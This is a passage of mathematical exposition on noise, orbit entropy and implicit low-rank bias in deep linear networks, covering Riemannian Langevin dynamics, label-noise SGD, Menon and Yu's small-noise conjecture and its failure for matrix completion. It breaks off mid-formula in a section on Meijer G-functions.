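Menon and Yu built a similar process for deep linear networks, which Menon describes in his survey. The weights stay balanced and move downhill on the loss. They also receive noise of variance $2/\beta$ per unit of time in each direction along the balanced orbit, and $2\kappa/\beta$ in each balanced direction perpendicular to it. The end-to-end matrix then obeys

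$$dX = -\operatorname{grad}F(X)\,dt + dB^{\kappa/\beta}, \qquad F = E - \frac{S}{\beta} .$$

Here $\operatorname{grad}$ is the gradient in the metric $g^N$, and $dB^{\kappa/\beta}$ is a step of Brownian motion in that metric, with strength $\kappa/\beta$. This is the Riemannian Langevin equation. At $\kappa=0$ the last term vanishes, and $X$ deterministically follows the steepest descent of the free energy.

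For $2\times2$ matrices at depth 2, the entropy force can be checked by hand. The balanced orbit consists of circles of radius $\sqrt{2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}$ in the space of weights. Tangential noise of variance $2/\beta$ increases the squared radius at the rate $2/\beta$, so the nuclear norm $\sigma_1+\sigma_2$ grows at the rate $1/\beta$. The equation for $X$ gives the same result in more detail:

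$$\dot\sigma_k = \frac1\beta\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

when the loss is flat. Both singular values grow by the same percentage, so the force enlarges the matrix without changing its shape.

At depth 3 the larger singular value grows faster even in relative terms. With singular values 1 and 0.01, these rates are $1.95/\beta$ and $1.04/\beta$. The metric slows the small singular value more than the steeper slope of the entropy there speeds it up.

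Menon's survey also states as a general principle that Brownian motion in the space of weights projects to Brownian motion in the space of matrices $X$. This is true only if all the orbits have the same volume. In the plane, for example, the distance of a Brownian particle from the origin drifts outwards at the rate $1/(2r)$, while Brownian motion on a half-line has no drift. Menon, Stromme and Vacher trace the missing correction to work from 1990. The Riemannian Langevin equation includes the correction.

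The equation also holds only until $X$ first becomes singular, which can happen in finite time with noise across the orbits.

### How much each volume counts

If the process settles into a steady state, we can find the density of $X$ by requiring that no probability flows on balance. Let $p$ be the density per unit of end-to-end volume. Drift carries probability at the rate $-p\operatorname{grad}F$ and noise spreads it at the rate $-(\kappa/\beta)\operatorname{grad}p$. These cancel when $\log p = -\beta F/\kappa$ plus a constant. Converting to ordinary volume adds the factor $\rho = \sqrt{\det g^N}$, so the stationary density is

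$$e^{-\beta E(X)/\kappa}\;\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O_X)^{1/\kappa}\;\rho(X) .$$

$\kappa$ sets the relative importance of the two volumes in this formula. At $\kappa=1$, where the noise is equally strong in all balanced directions, the volume factors are those of uniformly distributed balanced weights. When $\kappa$ is large and $\beta/\kappa$ is fixed, the orbit volume drops out and the end-to-end volume remains. When $\kappa$ is small, the orbit volume dominates, and the density concentrates on minimisers of the free energy as $\kappa$ tends to zero.

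In terms of the eigenvalues $h_{ij}$ of the metric operator, the two volume factors together are proportional to

$$|\det X|^{-(1-1/N)}\prod_{i<j}h_{ij}^{\frac{1}{2\kappa}-1} .$$

The contributions from pairs of singular values cancel at $\kappa = \tfrac12$. Above this value they favour pairs of small singular values, and below it they penalise such pairs. The next table gives the exponents of $s$ near matrices of rank $d-k$ for other noise ratios, at depth 3 and without the loss. As in the earlier comparison, a larger exponent means that low rank is rarer.

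| Noise ratio $\kappa$ | Volume factors | $k=2$ | $k=95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large, $\beta/\kappa$ fixed | $\rho$ | 1.33 | 3,008 |
| 1 | $\mathrm{vol}\cdot\rho$ | 2 | 5,985 |
| 1/2 | $\mathrm{vol}^2\cdot\rho$ | 2.67 | 8,962 |
| 1/10 | $\mathrm{vol}^{10}\cdot\rho$ | 8 | 32,775 |
| Ordinary volume, for comparison | 1 | 4 | 9,025 |

At $\kappa = 1/10$ these matrices are rarer than under ordinary volume. The model can therefore favour or disfavour low rank, depending on a noise ratio that the theory does not fix.

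A stationary distribution also requires the density to have a finite integral. In matrix completion the integral can diverge, because the loss does not depend on the unknown entries. In the $2\times2$ problem with known diagonal, at depth 2 and $\kappa=1$, making both free entries $t$ times larger reduces the density by a factor of about $t^{3/2}$, while the available area grows like $t^2$. The integral therefore diverges, and $X$ has no stationary distribution.

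### Minibatch noise points the wrong way

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random sample of the data, a minibatch. The resulting noise is perpendicular to the fibre, so it does not supply the random motion along the fibre that these models assume. The loss on each training example depends on the weights only through $X$, which is constant along the fibre, so the gradient for each example is perpendicular to the fibre. The same is true of any average of these gradients and of its random error. With three layers of width 100, the gradients at a given point span at most 10,000 of the 30,000 dimensions, and none of those lie along the balanced orbit.

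The case $\kappa=0$ assumes the opposite, with noise along the orbit and none across it. Menon acknowledges that the model is not minibatch SGD. He says it loosely corresponds to round-off error and leaves out the noise from finite steps, minibatches and random initialisation. Menon and Yu likewise call their work a step towards SGD.

Round-off error has only a tiny component along the orbit. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes a weight by at most about $6\times10^{-8}$ of its size. If the errors are independent and average to zero, a million of them raise the sum of squared weights by less than four billionths of its value. The resulting entropy force would be far too weak to determine where an ordinary training run ends.

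Menon, Stromme and Vacher start from the fact that stochastic gradients are perpendicular to the symmetry directions. They study a process with noise of strength $a$ across the orbits of a rotation group and strength $b$ along them. If the starting distribution has the same symmetry, they prove that the process has the same distribution at every time as one with equal noise $a$ in all directions and an extra drift

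$$-(a^2-b^2)\,\nabla\log\mathrm{vol} .$$

The proof requires $a$ and $b$ to agree near singular orbits, where the volume is not smooth. With noise only across the orbits, the extra drift points towards small orbits. The stationary density of the weights should then be proportional to $e^{-f}/\mathrm{vol}$ instead of $e^{-f}$, where $f$ is the loss. The paper leaves a rigorous proof of this limiting case open.

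This bias towards small orbits is relative to noise that is equal in all directions, which favours large orbits. In the plane, equal noise gives the distance $r$ a density proportional to $r\,e^{-f}$, because a circle's circumference is proportional to $r$. With purely radial noise, the density is proportional to $e^{-f}$. In general, dividing by the orbit volume cancels the volume gained by summing over the orbit. For balanced weights, this cancellation gives the first row of the table, where orbit volume has no effect on $X$.

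The theorem covers only part of the symmetry of a deep linear network, because inserting a general invertible matrix between layers does not preserve distances. Menon, Stromme and Vacher suggest using the subgroup of rotations. With three layers of width 100, rotations account for 9,900 of the fibre's 20,000 directions. The model would still add noise in the other 10,100, where gradients add none.

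Real gradient noise also changes in strength during training. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated its covariance exactly for random Gaussian inputs and a linear target. If the targets are noiseless, the noise vanishes once the network fits them. For balanced weights aligned with the target, a singular value $w$ that is growing towards its target $s$ has noise of variance

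$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,N^2\left(2(s-w)^2+v\right)w^{4-4/N}$$

per unit of time, where $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ the number of examples in a minibatch and $v$ the variance of the errors in the targets. With $v=0$ at depth 4, the noise peaks when $w$ reaches 60% of $s$ and then dies away. The stationary distribution is a single point, $w=s$, so no lasting noise remains to explore other weights.

In their experiments, SGD learned the singular values in the same decreasing order as gradient descent, but more slowly. When the targets had no errors, the largest singular value ended sharply concentrated at its target, while simulated noise of equal strength in all directions left it spread out. These tests provide little evidence about which perfect fit training reaches, because the data determine $X$ completely.

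### Label noise and finite steps

Gradient noise persists if the training targets receive a fresh random error at every step, a procedure known as label noise. Its effect on slow motion along a set of perfect fits is easiest to see in a valley. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses the loss

$$\tfrac12 a(y)\,x^2 + c(y),$$

where $x$ moves quickly across the valley and $y$ slowly along it. If the gradient in $x$ has noise of variance $\sigma_g^2$, then $x$ fluctuates with variance $\eta\sigma_g^2/(2a)$. Averaging the slope in $y$ over these fluctuations gives a force

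$$-\frac{\eta\sigma_g^2}{4}\,\frac{a'(y)}{a(y)}$$

towards the wider part of the valley. The width is proportional to $1/\sqrt a$, so with constant $\sigma_g$ this force is proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of the width. Here volume does affect training, but it is the volume of a band around the solutions, not that of an orbit.

With label noise, the curvature $a$ and the gradient noise are both larger where the output responds more strongly to the weights, and they are related by $\sigma_g^2 = va$. The force becomes $-\tfrac{\eta v}{4}a'(y)$, which is proportional to the derivative of the curvature rather than the derivative of the logarithm of a width.

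Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive a general version. They replace each finite step by a smooth flow that ends at nearly the same place, and find that to first order in $\eta$ the flow descends the modified loss

$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla \ell_B\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss on a random minibatch. They call the second term an effective entropy and its force an entropic force. The name can mislead, because the term measures the size of gradients and contains no volume.

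This force breaks most symmetries of the loss. Inserting $C$ and $C^{-1}$ between two layers leaves $L$ unchanged but generally changes the sizes of the gradients. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a continuous symmetry can survive robustly in the modified loss only if it preserves the norm of the weights. Rotations of the hidden layers preserve this norm and remain symmetries of the modified loss, so the force has no component along the balanced orbit.

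We can apply the formula to the $2\times2$ completion problem with 1s on the diagonal, at depth 2. Give each known entry independent label noise of variance $v$. Near a perfect fit, the added term is

$$\frac{\eta v}{4}\left(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2\right),$$

because every column of $W_1$ and every row of $W_2$ affects exactly one known entry. Label noise therefore acts like a small penalty on the squared weights. It drives them towards balance, where the term equals $\tfrac{\eta v}{2}(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$.

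For this problem, then, label noise lowers the nuclear norm, while the noise assumed in the Riemannian Langevin equation raises it. Lowering it does not guarantee low rank either. The nuclear norm of a perfect fit is at least 2, the sum of its diagonal entries, and all the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\a&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad -1\le a\le1,$$

attain this minimum. They include the identity, of rank 2, and the all-ones matrix, of rank 1.

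A similar calculation works at any depth if every entry of the gradient with respect to $X$ has independent noise of variance $v$. The squared gradient for layer $p$ then averages $v\,\|W_N\cdots W_{p+1}\|^2\,\|W_{p-1}\cdots W_1\|^2$, with an empty product counted as the identity. The nuclear norm of $X$ is at most $\|W_N\cdots W_{p+1}\|\,\|W_p\cdots W_1\|$ for each $p$. Combining these bounds with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means shows that the smallest possible added term in a fibre is

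$$\frac{\eta v}{4}\,N\,d^{2/N}\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)^{2-2/N},$$

which again increases with the nuclear norm.

At depth 3 or more, balanced weights usually do not attain this minimum. For singular values 8 and 1, the balanced layers are all $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, and the squared gradients add up to $93v$. The layers $\mathrm{diag}(2.20, 0.78)$, $1.65\,I$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2.20, 0.78)$ have the same product, but their squared gradients add up to about $89v$. Here the middle layer only rescales its input, and the two outer layers contribute equally to the difference between the singular values.

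This agrees with a theorem of Ziyin and colleagues on deep linear networks. At the global minimum of the modified loss, with no weight penalty and a vanishing step size, all hidden layers carry the same representation of the input up to rotation and scaling. They observed this alignment in pairs of six-layer networks trained separately on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits. A weight penalty favours balanced weights instead, and when both effects are present, the weights end up between the two solutions.

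Unequal label noise can disturb balance even at depth 2. Suppose $X$ is the $2\times2$ identity, the inputs are equally spread in all directions, and the label noise has variance 4 in the first output and 1 in the second. The added term is then smallest at $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1.12, 0.80)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.89, 1.26)$, not at two identity matrices, which are balanced.

### How slowly the noise acts

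For two scalar weights, the change in imbalance has an exact formula. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, show that each step multiplies $w_2^2-w_1^2$ by

$$1-\eta^2g^2,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the sampled loss with respect to the product. The imbalance therefore shrinks as long as the steps are small and $g$ does not die out. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $|g| = 0.1$, a thousandfold reduction takes about 6.9 million steps.

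Aladrah and colleagues derive a preference among products $w$ by measuring a thin band around the balanced weights. The volume in the band is proportional to $1/|w|$, so it is larger for products of small magnitude. Uniformly distributed balanced weights give $1/\sqrt{|w|}$ instead. The two differ because a band of fixed imbalance is thinner where the weights are larger. Aladrah and colleagues also assume that $w$ changes much faster than the imbalance. They derive a geometric weight for each $w$, but do not show that SGD visits products in proportion to it.

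Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, find the same slow effect in wide two-layer networks with a single output. At the start, each hidden unit has large incoming weights and a small outgoing weight. Label noise makes the outgoing weight oscillate, and the incoming weights shrink by amounts of order $\eta^2$ per step. Training such networks without noise mostly keeps the weights near their starting values, but with label noise they eventually move away, in a time proportional to $1/(\eta^2v)$, where $v$ is again the variance of the label noise.

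Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, obtained a sharper result for a continuous model of label noise at depth 2. They place the incoming and outgoing weights of each hidden unit side by side in a matrix $\Theta$. Gradient flow conserves $\det(\Theta^T\Theta)$, but label noise makes it decay exponentially from any initialization, at a rate that can be predicted exactly.

The result is about the rank of the weights, which can differ from the rank of $X$. For example, with one input, one output and two hidden units, the determinant is zero whenever the incoming and outgoing weight vectors are parallel, but their product can still be any number. When the layers are square, the hidden layer is narrower than the inputs and outputs combined, so the determinant is zero from the start and the theorem gives no information. For networks with one output, Varre and colleagues also found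 that the singular values of the first layer repel each other, with a repulsion similar to Dyson's. This pushes the larger values up and the smaller ones down, and they propose it as the mechanism behind low rank.

### Equal noise in every weight

A simpler model adds independent noise of variance $2/\beta$ per unit of time to every weight. This noise has a component along the fibre, but it does not keep the weights balanced. For two scalar weights, the variance of $w_2^2-w_1^2$ grows at the rate $8(w_1^2+w_2^2)/\beta$. If the weights start balanced with product 6 and $\beta = 10{,}000$, this imbalance has a standard deviation of about 1 after 100 units of time.

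Nothing stops this spread if the loss depends only on $X$. The stationary density would have to be proportional to $e^{-\beta E(X)}$ in weight space, but this function has an infinite integral because the fibres have infinite volume. The weights therefore keep spreading outwards along the fibres and never reach a steady state.

A penalty $\tfrac\mu2\sum_p\|W_p\|^2$ cures this. The stationary density becomes

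$$e^{-\beta E(X)}\,e^{-\frac{\beta\mu}{2}\sum_p\|W_p\|^2},$$

whose second factor is the density of independent Gaussian weights with variance $1/(\beta\mu)$, up to a constant. In the steady state, the density of $X$ is therefore $e^{-\beta E(X)}$ times its Gaussian-weighted volume, with unbalanced configurations included.

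## Which matrices minimise loss minus entropy

When noise acts only along the balanced orbit, $X$ moves steadily downhill on the free energy $F = E - S/\beta$. The loss pulls $X$ towards matrices that fit the data, while the entropy pushes every singular value up. Chen and colleagues worked out where these effects balance when the loss depends only on the singular values.

Their losses have the form

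$$E(X) = \varphi\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d f(\sigma_i)\Big),$$

where $f$ is convex and $\varphi$ never decreases. The proofs also need $\varphi$ to be convex, and the loss has to grow faster than the entropy as $X$ gets large. The main examples are the Schatten losses $E = \frac1p\sum_i\sigma_i^p$ with exponent $p\ge1$. At $p=1$ this is the nuclear norm, and at $p=2$ it is half the sum of the squared entries. The matrix completion loss is outside the class because it depends on individual entries. Chen and colleagues offer the class as an exactly solvable benchmark.

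They prove that all the singular values are equal at the only equilibrium. For a Schatten loss the common value is

$$\sigma_* = \left[\frac{d-1}{2\beta}\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\right]^{1/p}.$$

A scaling argument gives this size. Multiplying every singular value by $1+\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\sum_i\sigma_i^p$ and the entropy by about $\epsilon\,(1-\frac1N)\frac{d(d-1)}2$. At an equilibrium, the increase in loss equals the increase in entropy divided by $\beta$. Setting all $d$ singular values equal then gives the formula for $\sigma_*$. With $d=3$, $N=10$, $p=2$ and $\beta=5$, $\sigma_*$ is about 0.42.

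The zero matrix is the only minimiser of the Schatten loss alone. Any noise along the orbit, however weak, replaces it with a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which has full rank and stretches every direction equally. As the noise vanishes, the singular values stay equal and their common value $\sigma_*$ tends to zero. The descent does not change the singular vectors, so the starting matrix determines which orthogonal matrix appears.

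### Why unequal singular values cannot balance

At depth 2 the entropy pushes $\sigma_i$ upwards with strength

$$\frac1\beta\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{1}{2(\sigma_i+\sigma_k)} .$$

For singular values 3, 2 and 1, these strengths are $0.225/\beta$, $0.267/\beta$ and $0.292/\beta$, so the largest value gets the weakest push. A convex loss pulls the largest value down at least as hard as the others. So if the forces on the smallest value balance, the largest must be shrinking.

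The general proof makes the same comparison. Let $r(a,b)$ be the slope in $a$ of

$$\frac12\log\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^{2/N}-b^{2/N}} .$$

An equilibrium requires

$$\varphi'\,f'(\sigma_i) = \frac1\beta\sum_{k\ne i} r(\sigma_i,\sigma_k)$$

for every $i$. Suppose $\sigma_i>\sigma_j$. Since $f$ is convex, the left side is at least as large for $i$ as for $j$. On the right, Chen and colleagues show that $r(a,b)$ falls as $a$ grows, so every other singular value $\sigma_k$ pushes $\sigma_i$ less than it pushes $\sigma_j$.

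It remains to compare the pushes that $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ give each other. With $a>b$, the difference is

$$r(a,b)-r(b,a) = \frac{1}{a-b} - \frac{a^{2/N-1}+b^{2/N-1}}{N\,(a^{2/N}-b^{2/N})} .$$

The curve $t^{2/N-1}$ is convex, so the area under it between $b$ and $a$ is at most that of the trapezium with the same endpoints. The difference is therefore negative at depth 3 or more and zero at depth 2. This makes the right side of the equilibrium equation smaller for $i$ than for $j$, a contradiction.

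The contradiction needs at least one strict inequality, and there is a case with none. At $d=N=2$ and $p=1$,

$$F = (\sigma_1+\sigma_2) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\log(\sigma_1+\sigma_2) + \text{constant},$$

so every pair with $\sigma_1+\sigma_2 = 1/(2\beta)$ is a minimiser. The formula gives only the equal pair, $\sigma_*=1/(4\beta)$. The theorem as stated includes this case, but its claim of uniqueness fails there. Steepest descent changes both singular values by the same percentage, so a matrix that starts with singular values in the ratio 100 to 1 keeps that ratio.

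### Rates and concavity

Near the equilibrium, errors in overall size decay faster than differences between singular values. In the example with $\sigma_*\approx0.42$, the decay rates are 4.3 and 3.1 per unit of training time, respectively. Both rates fall as the noise weakens, because the metric slows changes in small singular values. Dividing the noise by 1,000 divides the rates by about 500.

Chen and colleagues also give an exact solution for the descent when the singular values start out equal. In the same example, singular values that start very close to zero reach half of $\sigma_*$ after about 2.1 units of time, although the loss alone would pull the matrix back to zero.

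The entropy is a strictly concave function of the singular values under the ordinary Euclidean distance, except when $d=N=2$. This gives a quicker proof for convex losses. If the singular values (3, 1) minimised the free energy, (1, 3) would have the same free energy, and their midpoint (2, 2) would have a lower one.

The entropy is not concave in the metric that training follows. Straight lines in that metric are straight in the coordinates $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^{1/N}$, the singular values of each layer. At $d=N=2$ the entropy is $\frac12\log(\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2)$ plus a constant. Moving from $(1,1)$ to $(1+t,1-t)$ raises the sum of squares from 2 to $2+2t^2$, so the entropy curves upwards along this line. The equilibrium is the same in either metric, but concavity does not give a rate of approach from far away, and the rates above hold only near the equilibrium.

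Menon and Yu, in a revised version of their paper, describe the entropy as concave on the space of matrices. That is too strong, as the matrices

$$X_t = \begin{pmatrix}1&-t\\t&1\end{pmatrix}$$

show. They form a straight line in that space, and both singular values of $X_t$ are $\sqrt{1+t^2}$. The entropy is therefore lowest at $t=0$ and rises in both directions. For a loss that depends on individual entries, the free energy need not be convex.

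### No repulsion

In his survey, Menon compares the entropy force to Coulomb repulsion, the force between equal electric charges. The comparison fits the eigenvalues in Dyson Brownian motion. With a quadratic loss and the same definition of free energy, their equilibrium satisfies

$$x_i = \frac2\beta\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{x_i-x_j} .$$

For three eigenvalues and $\beta=5$, the solution is $-0.77$, 0 and $0.77$. The three singular values in the network example are all 0.42.

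The entropy makes two singular values push each other upwards rather than apart, with equal force at depth 2. Contreras and colleagues find no repulsion in the entropy for complex or quaternionic weights either.

Menon suggested looking for a counterpart of the semicircle law, which describes how the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix spread out. With noise only along the orbits, there is no spread at any finite width, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that the infinite-width limit is also a single point. If noise also acts across the orbits, the stationary density of the singular values contains the Vandermonde factor of the end-to-end volume. This factor vanishes when two singular values coincide, so they repel each other.

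### The small-noise conjecture

Menon and Yu's conjecture about implicit bias concerns the set

$$\mathcal S_\beta = \operatorname*{argmin}_{X\ \text{invertible}} F(X) .$$

They propose that in matrix completion and similar problems, the limit of $\mathcal S_\beta$ as $\beta\to\infty$ consists of the solutions that gradient descent reaches. Menon's survey gives an earlier, more cautious version of this proposal, in which $\mathcal S_\beta$ is a single point and the noise comes from round-off errors. He adds that he has no rigorous results in this direction.

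The definition of the free energy fixes the direction of the preference. Let $X_\beta$ minimise $F$, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix that minimises the loss. Then $F(X_\beta)\le F(A)$ and $E(X_\beta)\ge E(A)$, so

$$S(X_\beta)\ge S(A) .$$

At every noise level, a free-energy minimiser has at least as much entropy as any invertible perfect fit. But orbit entropy tends to $-\infty$ as two or more singular values approach zero, so the low-rank fits that the conjecture is meant to explain have the least entropy.

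We can test the selection principle on a loss that the equilibrium theorem covers and that has many minimisers:

$$E(X) = \frac12\sum_i \max(\sigma_i-1,\,0)^2 .$$

The loss is zero whenever no singular value exceeds 1, so its minimisers include matrices of every rank. The free energy is smallest when all singular values equal the positive root of $\sigma(\sigma-1) = \frac{d-1}{2\beta}(1-\frac1N)$. This root tends to 1 as the noise vanishes, so the minimisers approach the orthogonal matrices. Noiseless gradient descent from singular values 2, 0.3 and 0.1 does not reach an orthogonal matrix. It ends at 1, 0.3 and 0.1, because the loss has zero gradient in the two smaller values.

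### Matrix completion has no free-energy minimiser

For matrix completion the difficulty is more basic, as a short calculation from the entropy formula shows. Suppose the entry in position $(i,j)$ is unknown. Take any matrix that stays invertible when we delete row $i$ and column $j$, and put a large number $t$ in position $(i,j)$. The loss does not depend on $t$. The largest singular value grows like $t$, and the others approach the singular values of the smaller matrix, which are positive. The entropy therefore grows like

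$$(d-1)\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\log t .$$

So the free energy has no lower bound, and $\mathcal S_\beta$ is empty for every $\beta$ whenever the depth and width are at least 2 and at least one entry is unknown. With three layers of width 100, doubling one unknown entry adds about 46 to the entropy once that entry is large. Menon asks, in the open problems at the end of his survey, what $\mathcal S_\beta$ looks like for the $2\times2$ problem with 1s on the diagonal, and how it varies with $\beta$ and the depth $N$. It is empty for every $\beta$ and every $N \ge 2$.

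Replacing global minimisers by local ones does not help in that problem. Let $x$ and $y$ be the diagonal entries and $a$ and $b$ the other two. If the determinant is positive,

$$(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2 = (x+y)^2+(a-b)^2 .$$

Moving $a$ and $b$ further apart by equal and opposite amounts raises both this sum and the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2 = xy-ab$, so the entropy rises while the loss stays the same. If the determinant is negative, increasing $|a+b|$ at fixed $a-b$ has the same effect. Both changes lower the free energy, so no invertible matrix is a local minimum.

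The escape to infinity is slow. On the matrices $X_t$ above, which all fit the unit diagonal, the entropy increases $t$ at a rate of about $t/(2\beta\sqrt{1+t^2})$ at depth 2. With $\beta=10{,}000$, raising a large $t$ by 1 takes about 20,000 units of time. Over any fixed training time, the path of $X$ approaches the noiseless path as $\beta\to\infty$ because the effect of the entropy over that time vanishes. Their agreement is therefore not evidence for or against entropy as a cause.

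Menon and Yu's revised paper keeps the conjecture in its original form and cites Chen and colleagues for partial results. Those results cover losses that are functions of the singular values, and Chen and colleagues list the role of entropy in matrix completion as an open question. Menon's survey notes that the completion loss does not grow at infinity, so a standard convergence theorem does not apply. The free energy has no minimiser for the same reason.

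### Ways to repair the conjecture

A small penalty $\frac\mu2\sum_p\|W_p\|^2$ on the weights would keep $X$ bounded. For balanced weights it equals $\frac{\mu N}2\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}$, which grows faster than the entropy. As $\beta\to\infty$ and $\mu\to0$, the free energy selects the perfect fits that minimise

$$\frac{\beta\mu N}{2}\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N} - S(X),$$

so the outcome depends on the product $\beta\mu$. In the $2\times2$ problem at depth 2, this expression is $\beta\mu(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)-\frac12\log(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$ plus a constant. If $\beta\mu$ is at least $\frac14$, it selects the fits with the smallest possible nuclear norm, 2, and these include the identity. If $\beta\mu$ is smaller, it selects larger matrices, with nuclear norm $1/(2\beta\mu)$.

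For larger matrices, any fixed value of $\beta\mu$ leads to rank $d-1$ or $d$, since the entropy is $-\infty$ at lower ranks. The $20\times20$ diagonal completion runs, however, ended near rank 1. For the minimiser to have such a low rank, $\beta\mu$ would have to tend to infinity, and then the penalty alone would determine which matrix is selected, with no effect from the entropy.

Portilheiro and colleagues study the same order of limits with noise in every weight and the whole fibre in place of the balanced orbit. If the noise vanishes before the penalty, a two-layer network selects the smallest nuclear norm. If the penalty vanishes first, an entropy remains that does favour nearly singular matrices. For $2\times2$ matrices its exponential is the average of

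$$\frac{1}{\|Xq\|}$$

over all unit vectors $q$, which is 1 for the identity and about 2.1 for singular values 1.99 and 0.01. In simulations with $4\times4$ matrices, a loss that determined $X$ completely and no penalty, the two smallest singular values approached the distribution that this entropy predicts.

This is the most promising replacement for orbit entropy, but the conjecture as stated still fails with it. In the $2\times2$ completion problem, the average falls only like one over the size of $X$, while the area of the plane of fits grows like the square of the size, so the total probability is infinite. If something else confined the unknown entries, the density on the perfect fits would be proportional to this average as the noise vanished. That density diverges only logarithmically near rank 1, so $X$ would remain spread over the whole plane, with a mild preference for nearly singular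 fits.

Reversing the sign of the entropy would give the free energy $E+S/\beta$, which favours small orbits. In the $2\times2$ problem at depth 3, the perfect fits with the smallest orbits are the all-ones matrix, around which the training runs cluster, and the matrix with $-1$ in both unknown positions. Menon and colleagues found a drift towards small orbits, but for balanced weights it only removes the orbit volume from the density of $X$, so it does not produce this free energy. The value of $E+S/\beta$ would also be $-\infty$ at every matrix of rank $d-2$ or less, whether or not the matrix fits the data.

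## Gaussian random weights and products of random matrices

If we draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau$, the product of the layers is a random matrix. Its probability density $p(X)$ at $X$ is the Gaussian-weighted volume. Noise in every weight together with a penalty $\frac\mu2\sum_p\|W_p\|^2$ gives the same density, with $\tau = 1/(\beta\mu)$, apart from the factor $e^{-\beta E(X)}$ for the loss.

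For invertible $X$ it is an integral over the whole fibre:

$$p(X) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\tau)^{Nd^2/2}}\int_{\text{fibre}}\frac{e^{-\sum_p\|W_p\|^2/(2\tau)}}{\sqrt{\det(JJ^T)}}\;d\mathrm{vol} .$$

As before, $J$ turns a small change in the weights into the resulting change in $X$. The denominator accounts for the uneven spacing of the fibres.

For calculations it is easier to choose the first $N-1$ layers freely. Call their product $P$, so that the last layer has to be $XP^{-1}$. A small change in the last layer changes $X$ by that amount times $P$. This multiplies each of the $d$ rows by $P$, so it stretches volume by $|\det P|^d$, and

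$$p(X) \propto \int |\det P|^{-d}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big[\sum_{p<N}\|W_p\|^2+\|XP^{-1}\|^2\Big]\Big)\,dW_1\cdots dW_{N-1} .$$

With two scalar weights the integral gives

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\tau}K_0\!\left(\frac{|x|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function. It diverges logarithmically at zero and falls off roughly like $e^{-|x|/\tau}$ for large $x$. With $\tau=1$, about 3.6% of products lie within 0.01 of zero, compared with 0.8% of single normal numbers.

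### Small variance and the nuclear norm

The $|x|$ in that exponential is the smallest value of $\frac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ on the hyperbola $w_2w_1=x$. For two matrix layers the corresponding minimum is the nuclear norm. To see this, write $X = U\Sigma V^T$ and use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\sum_i\sigma_i = \operatorname{Tr}(U^TW_2W_1V) \le \|W_2\|\,\|W_1\| \le \tfrac12\big(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2\big).$$

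Both inequalities become equalities when the weights are balanced. For small $\tau$ the density therefore contains the factor $e^{-\sum_i\sigma_i/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.1$, raising the nuclear norm by 1 divides this factor by about 22,000.

The rest of the density also has a simple form when $\tau$ is small. The weights then gather around the balanced orbit, where $1/\sqrt{\det(JJ^T)}$ equals the end-to-end density $\rho(X)$. Moving away from the orbit along the fibre raises half the sum of squares, with second derivative 2 per unit of length in every direction. That number is the same for every $X$, so the thickness of the cloud around the orbit does not favour any matrix. For invertible $X$ at any depth,

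$$p(X) \;\propto\; \mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O_X)\,\rho(X)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{N}{2\tau}\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}\Big)\qquad\text{as }\tau\to0 .$$

The Gaussian-weighted volume combines the orbit volume and the end-to-end volume in the same proportions as for uniformly distributed balanced weights, and adds a penalty on size. The approximation fails for singular values so small that $\sigma_i^{2/N}$ is comparable to $\tau$.

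In the $2\times2$ completion problem with 1s on the diagonal, consider the fits that have the same number $a$, from $-1$ to 1, in both unknown positions. The depth-2 penalty is the same for all of them because they all have nuclear norm 2, but the volume factors are proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-a^2}$. If we restrict the density to perfect fits and let $\tau$ shrink, 29% of the probability has $|a|>0.9$, against 10% for a uniform choice of $a$, so the preference for nearly singular matrices is mild. At depth 3 the exponent is $\frac{3}{2\tau}\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/3}$, which is smaller for the all-ones matrix than for the identity. At $\tau=0.1$ the exponential factor is about 490 times larger for the all-ones matrix, and as $\tau$ shrinks the probability concentrates on the two rank-1 fits, $a=\pm1$.

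### Meijer G-functions

When $\tau$ is not small, the exact densities involve Meijer G-functions, a large family that includes exponentials and Bessel functions. They arise because the moments of independent factors multiply. A standard normal number $w$ has

$$\mathbb E|w|^s = \frac{2^{s/2}}{\sqrt\pi}\,\Gamma\!\Big(\frac{s+1}2\Big),$$

so the product of $N$ of them has the $N$th power of this as its moment. Recovering the density from the moments gives

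$$p_N(x) = (2\pi)^{-N/2}\,\frac{1}{2\pi i}\int\Gamma(s)^N\Big(\frac{x^2}{2^N}\Big)^{-s}ds ,$$

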